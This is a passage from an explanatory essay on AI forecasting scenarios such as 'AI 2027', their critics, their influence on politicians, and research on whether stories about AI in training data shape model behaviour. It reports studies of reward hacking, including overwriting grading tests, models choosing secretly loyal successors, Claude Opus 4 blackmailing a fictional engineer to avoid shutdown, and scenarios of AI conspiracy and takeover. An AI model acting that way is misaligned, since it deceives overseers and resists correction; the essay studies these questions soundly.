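The biggest change came on 10 November. METR, which tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

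This supports the scenario's account of AI research, but it also shows how uncertain the forecasts are. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. The group admits that its model was wrong and hasn't settled on an explanation. The new estimate also covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

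Nearly all of this record concerns AI progress and the AI business. It doesn't test the political chapters, because the Oversight Committee first meets in October 2027 and Agent-5 begins advising officials that December. A good forecast of test scores and revenue is weak evidence that generals will take humans out of the loop or that a president will stop seeking second opinions. Those events depend on how institutions respond to AI, which the group's model of AI progress doesn't cover.

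Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post presenting the new scenario, says that a reader who missed the date could take the old one for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. The old scenario's technical predictions have held up better than its social ones. Kokotajlo expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, and nothing so complete has happened. One essay can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason to trust a scenario's political predictions less than its technical ones.

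### Critics and "scenario scrutiny"

The most detailed published criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its mathematics. It is *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models*, published in June 2025 by a physicist who writes as titotal. The forecast behind the scenario used METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. One version assumed that each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before.

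That assumption has a striking consequence. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, the one after that 4.05, and so on. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The model predicts that AI will handle tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, even if it can handle only very short ones at the start. Titotal objected that the curve had little justification and fitted past data poorly, and that a graph the group had shared did not match its model. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge the error in the graph. Up to early 2026, AI's actual progress on these tasks was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a correct central curve from their 2025 model, and 0.66 times the pace predicted by the mistaken curve.

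Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led the group to change its model, but he rejects the wider complaint that such exercises have little value. Titotal and Lifland can both be right. The November acceleration makes an early date look more plausible than it did when titotal wrote, but a forecast can be close to correct even if the argument for it is poor.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the scenario's later chapters underestimate defence. If the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters against a biological attack. This objection applies to many takeover stories, because the writer has to think hard about the AI's next move and can easily leave everyone else doing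 what they did at the start.

Buterin's argument requires a second AI that is willing to defend people. In the race ending, the second-strongest AI joins the conspiracy instead, but that is one more thing that has to happen for the AI to succeed.

The AI Futures Project makes a different case for detail. It recommends "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a proposed policy succeeds. A plan that sounds reasonable when stated briefly can prove unworkable once someone has to say who signs the agreement, who inspects the computers and what happens when one side cheats.

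The AI Futures Project applied this test to its own proposal in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Companies make their AI research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's AI computing. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The agreement is a proposal, but the group intends its account of what would follow as a prediction.

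Scrutiny of this kind is better at exposing bad plans than at confirming good ones. If knowledgeable people try repeatedly and can't write a believable path to success, the plan probably has a serious gap, but finding such a path shows only that success is possible. While writing *AI 2027*, for example, the group wanted a hopeful ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a pause of two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. Such an ending may be very unlikely, or five writers with similar views may have failed to imagine it.

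Even a scrutinised plan can rest on assumptions that its writers didn't notice. Tóth Csaba, a reader commenting under the *AI 2040* release post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), asked why the American government doesn't simply take over the AI companies. Tóth pointed out that nationalisation has precedents and that candidates would compete to offer the simplest answer to an unpopular industry.

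The same test is useful for stories of covert rule. Tegmark's tale reads smoothly until a reader asks what the fake film studios tell their auditors. Readers would have missed this problem in a summary that mentioned only "a network of front companies".

### Readers who build and govern

Stories can also influence the future they describe. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether this could happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film prompted a good question that people with access to the facts could answer, though it was not evidence that anyone had broken into such a computer.

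*AI 2027* has also reached politicians. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read it. In the same interview he worried that if America paused AI development, China might carry on. OpenBrain's supporters make the same argument in the story for continuing with Agent-4, so a warning about a race can also remind readers why they want to win it. Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. The invitation shows that senators are paying attention, but not that they agree with him.

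Lifland says that the scenario attracted more attention than he expected and that the year in its title drew much of that attention. He had hoped for more good alternative scenarios. If one story becomes much better known than the rest, readers may start from it and adjust, even if its writers consider its details unlikely. Yudkowsky warned of the same effect with films.

The people who run AI companies have their own favourite stories, and *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects examples. Elon Musk has recommended Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all praised or cited Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture. The Culture is a rich, peaceful society in which superintelligent Minds run nearly everything, and a secret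 service called Special Circumstances manipulates less advanced civilisations for what the Culture considers their own good.

Citizens know about the Minds' rule at home and mostly like it, so it is not covert. Special Circumstances is closer to the Omegas. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels give technology leaders an attractive way to talk about superintelligence without addressing the loss of democratic control. But they warn against assuming that these leaders are only trying to make fiction come true. An executive may build AI because of a novel, or may praise the novel because it makes an existing plan look good.

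### Stories as training data

AI models are also trained on these stories. A language model first learns by predicting text from an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. If that collection contains many stories about AIs that deceive their makers, the model might learn that AIs behave this way. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested at Anthropic whether a model picks up a behaviour from being trained on descriptions of it. Their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, covers the narrow case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They generated one set of documents saying that Claude often does this and another saying that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but did not demonstrate it. The largest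 model cheated in 4.7% of cases before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second.

The worst behaviour was rare. A smaller model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents. Realistic post-training reduced this to about zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception, though some milder effects remained. The experiment also used far more text about one model's bad habits than training data would normally contain.

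Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch to isolate the effect of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), which is small by 2026 standards. They trained each on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model's training data was ordinary web text, and another's was the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more models trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

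The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions and counted how often they chose the bad one. In one situation, based on a passage about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the model's task is to design its successor, which it can make either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents covered situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks.

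| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly made a difference, but the drop from 45% to 31% doesn't measure the effect of fiction alone, because the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as text about hostile robots. Extra text about hostile AI added only 6 points on the questions it covered and nothing on the others, while extra text about friendly AI had a large effect on both sets of questions.

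Post-training complicates the result. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with extra friendly text then made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary text. But the model with extra hostile text also behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They trained each model only once, and the models only had to choose between two written answers, which is much simpler than deceiving a government for two years.

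The evidence from a commercial model comes from tests set in a fictional company, where Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Anthropic later said it believed the behavior originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

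Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that post-training at the time consisted mostly of conversations, so it hadn't prepared Claude for acting on its own with tools. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

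The researchers then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with invented stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large, well-made set cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate test, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through further training. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because the researchers didn't remove stories about bad AIs, and adding stories about admirable ones could have helped whatever the cause was.

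The AI Futures Project had already answered people who thought it shouldn't publish frightening scenarios. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. The group expects training on difficult tasks to matter more in future, and thinks this could produce power-seeking without any influence from fiction. It cites the experiment by Hu and colleagues in support, because ordinary post-training removed most of the effect.

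The group also argues that one more story adds very little to the text AIs are trained on, and that companies worried about its effect can filter their data or add stories about good AIs. It says that if a superintelligence's behaviour depended on such details of its training data, its developers would already have failed.

The reply came before the two 2026 studies, which weaken its first argument. Tice and colleagues found that differences from pretraining could survive post-training, and Kutasov and colleagues found that gaps in post-training can let old expectations return. The argument that a single scenario is a drop in the ocean has held up better. In the first stage of their experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of hostile text, roughly 38,000 novels of 100,000 words each, and it had a modest effect. A single scenario is tiny by comparison, though the group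 concedes in a footnote to its reply that an eerily accurate one might lead a future AI to identify with its AI character.

These experiments measure whether reading about bad AIs makes a model more inclined to behave badly. A detailed story could also help a model that is already inclined to, by describing how an overseer might check its work or what an earlier schemer did to avoid notice. Tice and colleagues raise a similar concern about technical descriptions of monitoring, and suggest that developers may need to filter those out even if they leave the fiction in.
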